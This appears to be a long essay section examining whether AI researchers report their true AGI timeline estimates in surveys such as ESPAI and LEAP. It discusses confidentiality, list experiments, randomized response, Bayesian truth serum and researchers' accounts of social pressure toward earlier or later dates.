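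Kuran's theory implies that researchers should be fairly honest in surveys, since a confidential questionnaire resembles a secret ballot. This is less reassuring for people with well-known timelines, such as company heads, because forecasters tend to repeat their published forecasts even in anonymous surveys. Most AI researchers probably have no published forecast to repeat, since few have thought much about the question.

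A promise of secrecy does less to counter the scientific norms that Brysse and colleagues describe. A researcher who has spent twenty years learning not to claim more than she can prove may give a late date even if she is certain that nobody will see it. If she is planning her own career around an earlier date, her answer will not reflect her private estimate. The IPCC's caution is less relevant to AI surveys, because its reports need agreement among many scientists and governments, whereas ESPAI respondents answer alone.

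Among AI researchers, company staff may be the most subject to the kind of employer influence seen in analysts. Like the analysts' brokerage firms, their employers can benefit from optimistic forecasts, and employees may doubt that a survey is confidential. Scoring forecasts can encourage honesty on questions that are answered early. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a forecaster does best by being honest if her audience commits in advance to judging her only by the size of her error. LEAP's panelists have that kind of incentive for forecasts about the next few years, but scoring is unlikely to have much influence on forecasts that can't be checked until 2050.

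None of these studies gives a value of $k$ for AI researchers. If confidentiality reduced $k$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the five-year shift in the earlier example would fall to about 1.4 years. That would be small compared with the 17-year gap between ESPAI's two question formats.

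## Tests of whether people answer candidly

A promise of secrecy makes people more candid only if they believe it and it covers the audience they worry about. A researcher who fears her colleagues' opinion may answer more candidly once she knows they won't see her answers. If she cares what the survey's organisers think of her, she needs a promise that they can't tell which answers are hers.

### What surveys promise respondents

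ESPAI is confidential rather than anonymous, meaning that the organisers can tell who gave which answer but promise not to reveal it. On the opening page of the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts said that it would publish summary results and a dataset, and that in them "your responses will be kept anonymous". It also said that Katja Grace would control the data, that colleagues and contractors might have access to it, and that public authorities could obtain it through a lawful order. The survey software also recorded each person's location, IP address and timing.

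In 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed each researcher a private link to the survey and said that the results would be anonymized. They later looked up public information about some respondents, such as citation counts, and checked whether it was related to their HLMI forecasts. They presumably had to link answers to names to do this. That is normal in a confidential survey, but a cautious respondent could reasonably assume that somebody at AI Impacts could see her answers.

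Full anonymity would have made it harder to reduce non-response bias. The organisers need to know who replied in order to compare respondents with non-respondents, and they need somewhere to send the $50. (A separate company handled most of the payments.)

Most respondents probably had little to fear from AI Impacts. Hundreds of them let Grace and colleagues thank them by name in the January 2024 preprint of the 2023 results, which shows that they took part but not what they answered. Still, a respondent who knew of AI Impacts' links to people worried about AI might have given an earlier date to please the organisers, or a later one to show that she didn't share those worries.

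The 2022 opening page may also have encouraged candour by giving cautious scientists permission to speculate. It acknowledged that many questions involved great uncertainty and asked people to "just give us your current best guesses".

LEAP's organisers have a closer relationship with their respondents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult people like them. The organisers survey the panel every month and need some way to link each person's answers over time. Experts also explain their forecasts, in 92 words on average, and a written argument is easier to recognise than a number. The project's academic collaborators include well-known AI researchers such as Arvind Narayanan and Florian Tramèr, whom some panelists probably know. The closer relationship could make panelists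 more guarded, but having to give reasons could also make them think harder. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

### Comparing named and anonymous answers

The simplest way to detect misreporting is to ask two random groups the same question under different conditions. The organisers tell one group that they will publish its answers with names, and tell the other that nobody will be able to trace its answers. The two groups should have the same private estimates on average, so any large difference in their answers must come from the conditions. The comparisons between named and anonymous economists used separate surveys with different participants, not random groups, so the participants' private estimates may also have differed.

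The method measures the effect directly in years, and a sample as large as ESPAI's in 2023 could reveal a shift of about three.

It is better to randomly assign people to groups after they have started the survey, and to count how many in each group then leave. If the invitation says that answers will be published under respondents' names, people who dislike being quoted will ignore it, and those who remain in the named group will be unusually bold.

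Even a well-run experiment of this kind would mainly show how far public statements differ from confidential answers. To find out whether confidential answers differ from private estimates, the organisers would have to compare ordinary confidentiality with stronger protection. Half of the respondents could receive the usual private link, while the other half used a shared link to a page that recorded no IP addresses and asked nothing about their careers. If the second group gave earlier dates, that would be good evidence that researchers normally report later dates than they believe. If it gave later dates, researchers would seem to normally exaggerate how soon HLMI will come.

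Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. Respondents might have been candid all along, or they might not have believed the stronger promise of secrecy. Some might also adjust their answers out of scientific caution, which no such promise would change.

### A list experiment on short timelines

A list experiment hides each person's answer from everyone, including the organisers. Suppose a surveyor wants to know how many AI researchers would agree with the statement "I expect HLMI within ten years". She gives a random half of them four harmless statements:

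- I have reviewed a conference paper this year.
- I have worked in more than one country.
- I have written a program in Fortran.
- I have taught undergraduates.

The other half receives the same four statements plus the one about HLMI. Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, so someone who answers "three" reveals almost nothing about her timeline.

If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second group's is 2.2, the extra statement must have added 0.4 per person, so an estimated 40% of researchers expect HLMI within ten years. If only 30% of a third group say so when asked directly, a quarter of the people who hold this view seem to be hiding it. If the list had instead given 20%, some people would seem to be claiming a short timeline that they don't hold.

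These numbers are invented, but they show why list experiments need so many people. Suppose each group has 500 members and the individual counts have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference between the averages is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{500}+\frac{1^2}{500}}\approx 0.063,$$

or about 6 percentage points. The 95% range for the estimate runs from about 28% to 52%. Since that includes 30%, the apparent gap of 10 points could easily be chance.

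Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take 3,200 people in each group, because $2/0.025^2=3{,}200$. Each group would be larger than the entire ESPAI 2023 sample of 2,778. At that survey's response rate of 15%, the organisers would have to invite about 43,000 researchers to fill both groups, but in 2023 they had only 18,459 working addresses. A direct question would need about 340 people for the same precision. The list experiment needs many more because most of the variation in the counts comes from Fortran, teaching and the other irrelevant statements.

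If ESPAI had used its entire 2023 sample for this one experiment, the standard error would have been about 3.8 points. The experiment would probably have detected a gap of 10 points, but not one of 5.

The method also assumes that respondents count honestly and that the extra statement does not change how they count the others. Someone for whom all five statements are true would reveal her timeline by answering "five", so the list should include a statement that is true of few people. Fortran may not be rare enough among older researchers. The result is only the percentage of people who expect HLMI within ten years. To estimate a median date, the surveyor would have to repeat the experiment with several different periods.

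### Randomized response

In a randomized response survey, each respondent tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" whatever she believes, and if it lands tails, she answers truthfully. This protects her because nobody who sees a "yes" can tell whether it reflects her belief or the coin toss.

The surveyor can still work out the percentage for the group. If a share $\pi$ of researchers expect HLMI within ten years, the share who answer "yes" should be

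$$\lambda = 0.5+0.5\,\pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = 2\lambda-1.$$

If 70% answer "yes", an estimated 40% hold the view. With 1,000 people, the standard error would be about 3 points, half that of the list experiment with the same number of people.

The greater precision depends on people following the instructions. Some respondents may refuse to write "yes" to a statement they find embarrassing, even when they toss heads and the instructions require it. Suppose one in ten of those who toss heads writes "no" instead. The share of "yes" answers falls from 70% to 65%, and the estimate falls from 40% to 30%. In the example above, the survey would then detect none of the hidden short timelines. AI researchers would easily understand the method, but they might not bother to find a coin.

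### Bayesian truth serum

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT introduced in 2004, rewards people for honest answers even if nobody can check them. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. Her answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If $x_k$ is the share of respondents who give answer $k$, and $y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, then anyone who gave that answer scores

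$$\log\frac{x_k}{y_k}.$$

Suppose 40% of researchers say they expect HLMI within ten years, but the typical prediction of that share was 25%. Using natural logarithms, everyone who said "yes" scores $\log(0.40/0.25)\approx 0.47$, and everyone who said "no" scores $\log(0.60/0.75)\approx -0.22$. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

This scoring can encourage honesty even though respondents don't know in advance which answer will be surprisingly common, because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A researcher who expects HLMI within ten years will usually think that view is more common than her sceptical colleagues think it is. She should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common it is, which would give "yes" a high score. For the same reason, a sceptic should expect to do best by answering "no". Prelec showed that, under certain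 assumptions and in a large enough group, honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest.

One of those assumptions could fail for timelines. A researcher with short timelines may have heard them ridiculed so often that she thinks her view is even rarer than her colleagues suppose, so she would expect "yes" to score badly. The serum also doesn't help when a researcher has no settled estimate to report.

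LEAP's forecasts of the panel's future votes resemble the predictions used in the Bayesian truth serum, but that method also needs each person's own answer to the same question.

### Psychologists and questionable research practices

The closest precedent for testing AI researchers' candour is an experiment published in 2012. The organisers emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities an anonymous survey about ten questionable research practices, from leaving out some of a study's results to falsifying data, and 2,155 (36%) answered.

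The organisers donated to charity on behalf of every participant. They told one randomly chosen group only about the donation. They told the other group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful its answers were, as judged by Bayesian truth serum. The psychologists in this second group didn't receive the formula, but they got a link to the article that explained it. The table shows, for some of the practices, the percentage who admitted to them.

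| Practice | Ordinary donation | Donation tied to truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only two of the ten differences, those for stopping early and for unexpected findings, were clear after allowing for the number of comparisons. Excluding falsification, the incentive raised the average admission rate from 33.0% to 36.6%, a modest effect even though the survey concerned behaviour that could damage a career. The effect tended to be larger for practices that psychologists found harder to defend, but this pattern was much weaker without falsification.

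The psychologists also estimated how many of their colleagues had used each practice, and how many of those would admit it. The second estimate gives another way to correct for dishonesty, which would be easy to apply to timelines. Suppose 30% of AI researchers say they expect HLMI within ten years, and respondents think 75% of the people with that view would admit it in a survey. The true share would then be $0.30/0.75=40\%$. But this correction is only as accurate as researchers' guesses about each other's honesty. Fewer than 2% of the psychologists admitted falsifying data, while combining all three kinds of answer gave an estimate of about 9% for the true figure, and much of that difference comes from what they suspected about other people.

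In a smaller survey by the same team, the response options mattered more than the truth incentive had. Among 133 people at a conference of behavioural researchers, those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to an average of 3.8 out of 25 practices. Those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to an average of 6.0. Apparently, some people who had done something once or twice answered "no" when the only other option was "yes".

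Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz criticised the 2012 results in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (2016), pointing out that the share of psychologists who have ever done something is not the same as how often psychologists do it. They asked German psychologists about both and got far lower estimates of how common the practices were. This is a serious objection to claims that such practices are normal in psychology, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two random groups.

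Nobody checked what the psychologists in that comparison had done, so the admission rates may have been higher partly because some respondents, wanting to help a charity, confessed to more than they had done. A third of the respondents also quit before finishing the survey, and those with the most to hide may have been among them.

### How large the bias might be for timelines

Research on other sensitive topics suggests that usually only a minority of people hide their answers. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined three decades of list experiments and compared their results with answers to direct questions. The typical bias was smaller than 10 percentage points, and on some topics it was close to zero.

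A bias of that size would move ESPAI's headline date by a few years at most. Suppose one respondent in ten privately gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2047 but writes 30%. The average probability for 2047 would be 5 points too low. Since the probability in the 2023 forecast rises by about two points a year, the published date would be two or three years too late. If the same number of people overstated their probability by as much, the date would be too early by a similar amount.

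It is unclear whether evidence from other topics applies to AI timelines. People have a much stronger reason to lie about illegal or shameful behaviour than about an unfashionable forecast. But people usually know whether they have falsified data, while few can say exactly when they expect HLMI. A researcher who would never deny a fact may find it easy to shift her estimate by ten years, because she can tell herself that the new date is just as reasonable.

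A direct test would be much better than an analogy with psychologists. ESPAI's organisers randomise the wording of questions and which questions people receive, and in the 2023 pilot they also randomised payment. But Grace and colleagues describe no random variation in confidentiality, and no list experiment, randomized response or Bayesian truth serum. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because nothing in the survey can distinguish a sincere answer from a consistently shaded one. Promising half of the next ESPAI sample stronger confidentiality would be the easiest way to start filling this gap, since it would require no additional respondents.

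### What researchers think their colleagues expect

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. This is the nearest substitute in ESPAI for a test of candor. Of the respondents, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

This is some evidence against an extreme form of pluralistic ignorance. If most researchers privately expected HLMI within a few years but thought their colleagues expected it in the next century, many more than 10% should have answered "a lot". A milder version remains possible, because someone who expects HLMI in 2035 and thinks her typical colleague expects it in 2050 could easily call that a moderate disagreement.

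The 44% who saw little disagreement may be more surprising. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the middle half of the 2023 respondents gave full automation anything from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048. For all of the 44% to be right, "not much" would have to cover most of that range. Some of them probably imagined that their colleagues' views were closer to their own than they really were. (The comparison is rough, because Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, which widened the spread.)

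The question doesn't ask whether the typical researcher expects HLMI earlier or later than the respondent does, so it can't show the direction of any misjudgement. The answers may also be uncandid, because a person who has just given a respectable date instead of the one she believes may say that she agrees with her colleagues to be consistent.

The question would be much more useful if it also asked whether respondents expected HLMI earlier or later than the typical researcher. At most half of a group can expect HLMI earlier than the group's median. If 80% of respondents said they expected it earlier than the typical researcher, at least 30% would have to be wrong about their colleagues, whatever the true dates were. In the shading formula, that kind of error allows the wish to fit in to move the median. AI Impacts may already have part of the answer, because the same respondents also gave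 timelines. If those who said they disagreed "a lot" mostly gave very early dates, they probably thought the typical researcher expected HLMI later than they did.

The same 671 people also answered a question about why others worry about AI's future risks, and 55% thought these concerns were almost entirely or largely due to misunderstandings of AI research. The question was about risk rather than timelines, but the result suggests that people who sound alarmed have some reason to expect colleagues to consider them ill-informed.

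Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, measured how far researchers misjudge their peers' views. In May and June 2022, they asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements and what percentage of their peers they thought would agree. The main results come from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of everyone who had.

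Respondents made their largest error about scaling. On average, they predicted that 47% would agree that existing techniques, with enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. The people who felt completely certain of their predictions had the largest average error.

Respondents predicted their colleagues' views on AGI much more accurately, though the survey didn't define the term. Fifty-seven percent agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward AGI, and respondents predicted a near-even split. But this may overstate how well they knew their colleagues' views. Someone with no idea what others think may guess about 50%, which is close if the true figure is 57% but far off if it is 17%. Such guessing can't explain all of the results, because respondents predicted well under 50% agreement with some opinions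 that half of them held.

If NLP researchers had misjudged their colleagues' timelines in the same way as their colleagues' views on scaling, they would have thought their colleagues expected HLMI earlier than they really did. The wish to fit in would then have led them to give earlier dates in surveys, whereas the usual worry is that researchers give later dates for fear of sounding alarmist. This is speculative, since an opinion about methods is not a forecast of a date, and the survey took place before ChatGPT's release changed what many researchers thought. More than a third of the respondents also heard about the survey through Twitter, where enthusiasts for scaling may have been especially visible.

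Another result suggests that researchers will tell a survey things they seldom say in public. Of those surveyed, 67% agreed that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had predicted. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's standards may be less likely to voice their views publicly, or that those who do may seem less representative than they are.

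## What researchers say about speaking openly

Without a controlled test of candour, the most direct evidence comes from researchers who describe the consequences they face for speaking openly. Their accounts cover both when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, which people often confuse. A researcher can be frank about one and guarded about the other. For example, an engineer at a start-up might tell investors that AGI will come by 2030 but never mention her fear that it could kill everyone, while a professor might sign an open letter about extinction without telling anyone when he expects AGI to arrive.

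Most of the testimony is about danger, but it has some bearing on timelines. People who think AGI is centuries away will find a warning about it ridiculous, so someone who gives one reveals that they don't think it is that far off.

### Memories of failed promises

AI has been through several "AI winters", periods when researchers' promises failed and funders lost interest. Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, blames this history for his colleagues' silence about danger. By 2012, he writes, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and were working on narrower goals such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question, researchers were quick to call them ignorant. Krueger had assumed the experts must have good reasons not to worry, but after ten years in the field he decided the reasons were mainly cultural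 and historical.

Krueger describes people who stopped thinking about a question, which is different from hiding an answer to it. He includes himself, since before 2012 he didn't expect human-level AI in his lifetime.

In 2019, a commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that many researchers, especially those who remembered the AI winters, feared the field would lose credibility and funding if the hype collapsed. The commenter added that they considered long timelines more scientifically respectable. These concerns could lead researchers to deliberately give later dates than they believe, although someone who has watched two booms fail may also sincerely expect the third to fail.

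Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complained in 2022 that ideas about AGI spread far too slowly among machine learning researchers. When one researcher changes their mind, he wrote, they usually don't tell their peers, because they don't want to sound weird or seem to be attacking the field. He thought researchers felt pressure both to play AI up so that their work sounds important and to play it down so that they sound serious. One way to satisfy both pressures is to say that AI will have huge effects "someday" without naming a year. If he is right, the pressure mainly makes researchers vague, and a survey that requires a number might get around that.

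Bensinger was describing other people, and he wanted them to be more alarmed, but some of those who replied to him wrote from their own experience. One had worked in the AI laboratory of a large technology company, where raising the safety of AGI was a faux pas even over lunch. Colleagues found it distracting, and also rude because it implied that their work was harmful. This account suggests that people hold back their views about danger. Another person, also from a large technology company, wrote that people there were so absorbed in everyday technical problems that they had neither the time nor the incentive to form views about the distant future, which suggests that many have no such views to withhold.

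Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) that for fifty years applicants for public money had described only the benefits of their research, because mentioning possible harm would cost them the grant. He said this was changing, and that funders were starting to see awareness of possible harm as a good trait. He also said that people worried about human extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for it, because before 2018 it was hard to talk about bad outcomes at all.

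When Critch talked about the danger of AI at the NeurIPS conference, some of the reactions were about timing. People asked how he could worry about extinction when robots couldn't yet tie knots or fold laundry. Others said that things were crazy and anything could happen. He guessed that 30% or more were at least open to the possibility of extinction, compared with roughly none six years earlier. He called this a very rough impression and noted that he heard only from people polite enough to talk to him.

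In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch writes that in 2010 Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning professor, convinced him that AGI would arrive in their lifetimes. Ng later became known for comparing worries about AGI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. This is weak evidence that Ng publicly denied what he privately believed. Critch is the only source for the story, and the two positions don't really conflict, since someone who expects AGI in forty years can think it too early to worry. Ng may also have changed his mind.

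Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, are the most famous researchers to have changed their public position. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He also told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. That July, Bengio told the US Senate that human-level AI, which he and other researchers had expected to take decades or even centuries, might be only years or decades away.

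Hinton's remark about Google is good evidence that a job can restrict what a scientist says about danger. But both men report that they changed their minds about dates, not that they had kept an early estimate secret. If that is accurate, a late date from either of them in a 2018 survey would have reflected what he believed.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described the statement as a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He said that even people within AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", when many others privately had such concerns. His description nearly matches the definition of pluralistic ignorance, but it is about danger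 rather than timelines, and he was promoting the statement at the time.

### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers, 92 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates described how AI had advanced since 2012 and how it might continue to advance, perhaps until machines could replace all current human jobs, including those of chief executives and scientists. Gates then asked whether this would ever happen and, if so, when.

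An analysis of the transcripts puts each person in one category, using the soonest date for most of those who gave several:

| Answer | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19 |
| 50 to 200 years | 24 |
| More than 200 years | 9 |
| A very wide range | 20 |
| Never | 21 |
| No clear answer | 4 |

A few months later, ESPAI 2022 surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 38 years. Only a fifth of Gates's interviewees clearly expected such systems within 50 years. If questionnaires made researchers sound more cautious than they are in conversation, one would expect shorter timelines in the interviews than in the survey.

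The difference in wording makes the comparison less striking. Gates asked about replacing all human jobs, which is closer to FAOL than to HLMI, and ESPAI's respondents put FAOL 142 years away. The interviewees' answers fall between ESPAI's dates for HLMI and FAOL, so the wording may account for the whole difference, without any difference in candour. The interviews were also not private, since they were recorded conversations with a stranger.

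The interviews are more useful as evidence of how unsettled people's estimates were. Nine of the 97 said at one point that such AI would never come and at another gave a period in which it would. Altogether, 21 gave more than one kind of answer. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, although it covered risk as well as dates. An hour's talk can hardly have done that to people with firm, carefully hidden forecasts. (The coding was rough, since one person did most of it and nobody checked all of it.)

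The invitation to talk asked about the benefits and risks of AI and did not mention AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors accepted, and thought those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time, liked discussing their work or wanted the payment. People nervous about their reputation probably did not accept.

### When silence comes from unfamiliarity

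A researcher who never mentions AI risk might be afraid to, or might not know the arguments, and outsiders can't tell which. Of Gates's interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured this unfamiliarity in 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. One term he asked about was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Most arguments that AI could be dangerous rely on this idea. 21% of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (correlation −0.23).

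The correlation doesn't establish which came first, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that quiet colleagues are secretly worried. Many of them were probably quiet because they had never encountered the argument, and 77% of the whole group were willing to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

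The link is much less clear for dates. Field asked whether "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to agree, but the correlation was only −0.14 and could easily have been chance. With roughly 80 usable answers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.08, so familiarity might matter as much for dates as for danger, or not at all.

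The statement also combines a forecast with a judgement, so two people who both expect AGI in 2050 could disagree about whether that is too far away to worry about. Field's "timelines" don't show what respondents forecast, because they record when respondents thought people *should* build AGI. Someone who answered "eventually, but not soon" may have expected AGI next year.

### Pressure toward earlier dates

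In 2019, Jessica Taylor, who had co-written a research agenda on AI safety, argued in an essay that short timelines were a scam. She thought money distorted predictions because a project is easier to fund if its goal seems close. Her example was the Human Brain Project, which received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union. Its founder had predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, but by 2013 many people considered it a failure. She also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

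Fear of rivals could have the same effect, Taylor argued. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million trying to build AI with massively parallel computers, and people elsewhere used it to justify their own spending. She thought people were using the same reasoning when they talked of building AGI before a less careful competitor did. Finally, she argued that the field punished its critics, such as Hubert Dreyfus in the 1960s and Gary Marcus in her own time. This last argument was weaker. It relied heavily on replies to a tweet, and Zachary Lipton, a professor she quoted, objected that she had left out the context and that he was quite sceptical about AGI arriving soon.

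The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic. But most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, and he thought somebody could write an equally persuasive essay about bias toward late dates. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written that essay honestly, and that a bias in one direction does not disappear because another exists. Her second point is true, but neither of them had measured the size of the two biases, so we can't tell from their exchange which way survey answers lean on balance.

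One commenter argued that researchers who say AGI is very far off, but that today's narrower AI will transform industry, get most of the benefits of sounding important without having to answer awkward questions about the consequences. Another thought that universities and nonprofits also have a reason to exaggerate, since people want expert advice about a technology with great promise and great danger.

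The word "scam" caused a separate argument because it suggests that people with short timelines are lying. Taylor said that the same pressures work whether or not anyone is aware of them, and often work better if nobody is. But awareness matters a great deal when judging whether surveys reflect private beliefs. Suppose an employee whose shares depend on AGI arriving soon has talked herself into 2028. Her answer may be biased, but she would give it even in a completely secret survey, because she believes it.

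Social pressure can also push people to give earlier dates. A participant in the same discussion noticed that people answered each other's long-term plans with "but timelines are short", meaning roughly 5 to 25 years. He doubted that most of them were making ten-year plans themselves. More recently, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum described the people who promote near-term AGI as insular and closed to even gentle criticism. Both critics disliked the norm, but their complaints suggest that in some circles people would be embarrassed to give a date as late as 2070.

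The pressure can be hard to detect even in a published calculation. In another online discussion, a commenter suspected that social pressure was why a well-known forecasting model from the funder Open Philanthropy gave a date in the 2050s, since other reasonable assumptions would have given an earlier one. The commenter admitted that they could not show anyone had chosen the assumptions for that reason. A forecaster who has to choose a dozen uncertain numbers can reach a socially acceptable date without feeling dishonest about any of the choices.

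### The fear of crying wolf

People who are worried about AI have their own reason to avoid predicting early dates. If someone publicly predicts AGI by 2027 and it hasn't come by 2028, they will look foolish, and others may ignore the next warning. One writer deeply worried about AI said he shook his head at the title of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, because he thought it gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. He added that he hadn't bothered to object. His silence would have made people worried about AI look more united around short timelines than they were.

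Someone who has already given an early date can be tempted to stick to it, because moving it later looks like a retreat. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including Hinton and Bengio. After a run of disappointing news about AI, the interviewers wanted to know whether these people were "quietly adjusting their timelines". The word "quietly" implies that they might be reluctant to announce a later date, just as an academic might be reluctant to announce an early one.

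*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* takes the opposite view of credibility. It argues that people get a more serious hearing when they speak as if the threat from AI is obvious, and that acting as if their fear is shameful teaches others to treat it that way. This is advice to campaigners about danger rather than timelines, but it implies that its intended readers often hold bolder views than they express.

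### Silence to avoid speeding up research

Some researchers may not explain their timelines because they think doing so would cause harm. In the discussion of Taylor's essay, one participant imagined somebody who expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would work well together. Saying so publicly could prompt someone to combine them. The people with the best reasons to expect AGI soon would then be the least willing to share them.

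But this is a reason to hide an argument more than a date. Another participant replied that such a person could publish her probabilities and say how much of her reasoning she was withholding. She would have even less to fear from a confidential questionnaire that collects only numbers. Taylor doubted that secrecy was justified at all, and suggested that anyone with a dangerous secret could show it to a third person both sides trusted.

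In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic would also have had good reason to redact it to protect a commercial lead.

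The redactions matter because unequal information can look exactly like a lack of candour. Imagine two researchers who both give AGI a 20% chance by 2032. One of them joins a laboratory and sees internal results that are three times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Her odds change from 1 to 4 to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times 3=\frac{3}{4},$$

which is a probability of about 43%. Her friend at the university still says 20%. Both are telling the truth, but since she can't explain what changed her mind, he may well conclude that she has started repeating her employer's marketing.

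When laboratory staff give earlier dates than academics, this doesn't by itself show that either group is misstating what it believes. It may not show that the staff are better informed either. They also have shares, ambitious colleagues and a reason to believe that their work is historic, and an outsider who can't see the evidence has no good way to separate these influences.

### Named statements in 2026

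By 2026, some researchers could give very early dates with little obvious risk to themselves. Hassabis gave his estimate of two to three years in October, and in November Digg reported that Shane Legg, another founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Legg's forecast is specific enough to check within about thirteen months. Neither man risks his career by sounding bold, and their company may benefit from it, so their openness is little evidence of what a junior lecturer would dare to say.

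The July appeal by AI company employees for tools to pace AI development is better evidence about ordinary staff, but it gives no year and is mostly about danger. Signing alongside a thousand others is also much safer than speaking alone. In Kuran's theory, people with high thresholds can join such an act once enough others have.

In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and posted a warning about AI that spread far beyond the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people were alarmed to learn that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, often at 10% or 20%. Researchers had made little secret of these numbers. They discussed them regularly, and ESPAI had published its own for years, but few people outside the field paid attention.

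Coxon spoke as he left Anthropic, but several colleagues supported him while still working there. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

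Hubinger's estimate is about danger, but it also sets a minimum for his timeline. If $A$ is the arrival within ten years of AI capable of causing extinction, and $E$ is extinction by AI within that time, then

$$P(E)=P(A)\times P(E\mid A).$$

Since $P(E)$ is above 10%, $P(A)$ must be too. If he thinks such an AI would have a one in four chance of killing everyone within the decade, $P(A)$ must be above 40%. We can therefore infer something about dates from statements about danger, but usually only a lower limit on $P(A)$.

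Hinton left his employer before speaking freely in 2023, while Hubinger and his colleagues criticised theirs, Anthropic, and stayed. Sounding alarmed has probably become less risky, at least in some laboratories, though Anthropic may be unusually tolerant because it regularly issues its own warnings about AI. The statements also come only from people who think AGI is close or dangerous, so they don't show how comfortable someone at the same company would feel saying that it is forty years away.

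### Who comes forward

These accounts are strong evidence that researchers feel pressure about what they say. But almost all of them are about speaking aloud or under one's own name, and none describes writing a false date on a confidential questionnaire.

The number of complaints is also a poor guide to which pressure is stronger. After years of rapid progress, it is more flattering for researchers to say that colleagues laughed at their early forecasts than to admit that they named an early date to please their employer. Suppose 100 researchers feel pressure to give later dates and another 100 feel equal pressure to give earlier ones. If a fifth of the first group talk about it but only a twentieth of the second, we will hear 20 stories from the first group and 5 from the second, and will probably conclude that researchers are hiding short timelines.

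Some of the people under the most pressure to hide their views can't openly say so. A participant in the 2019 discussion gave the example of a student who hopes to advise governments and hides an unpopular opinion. If she said under her own name that she was hiding her views on a subject, she would be admitting that she had something to hide.

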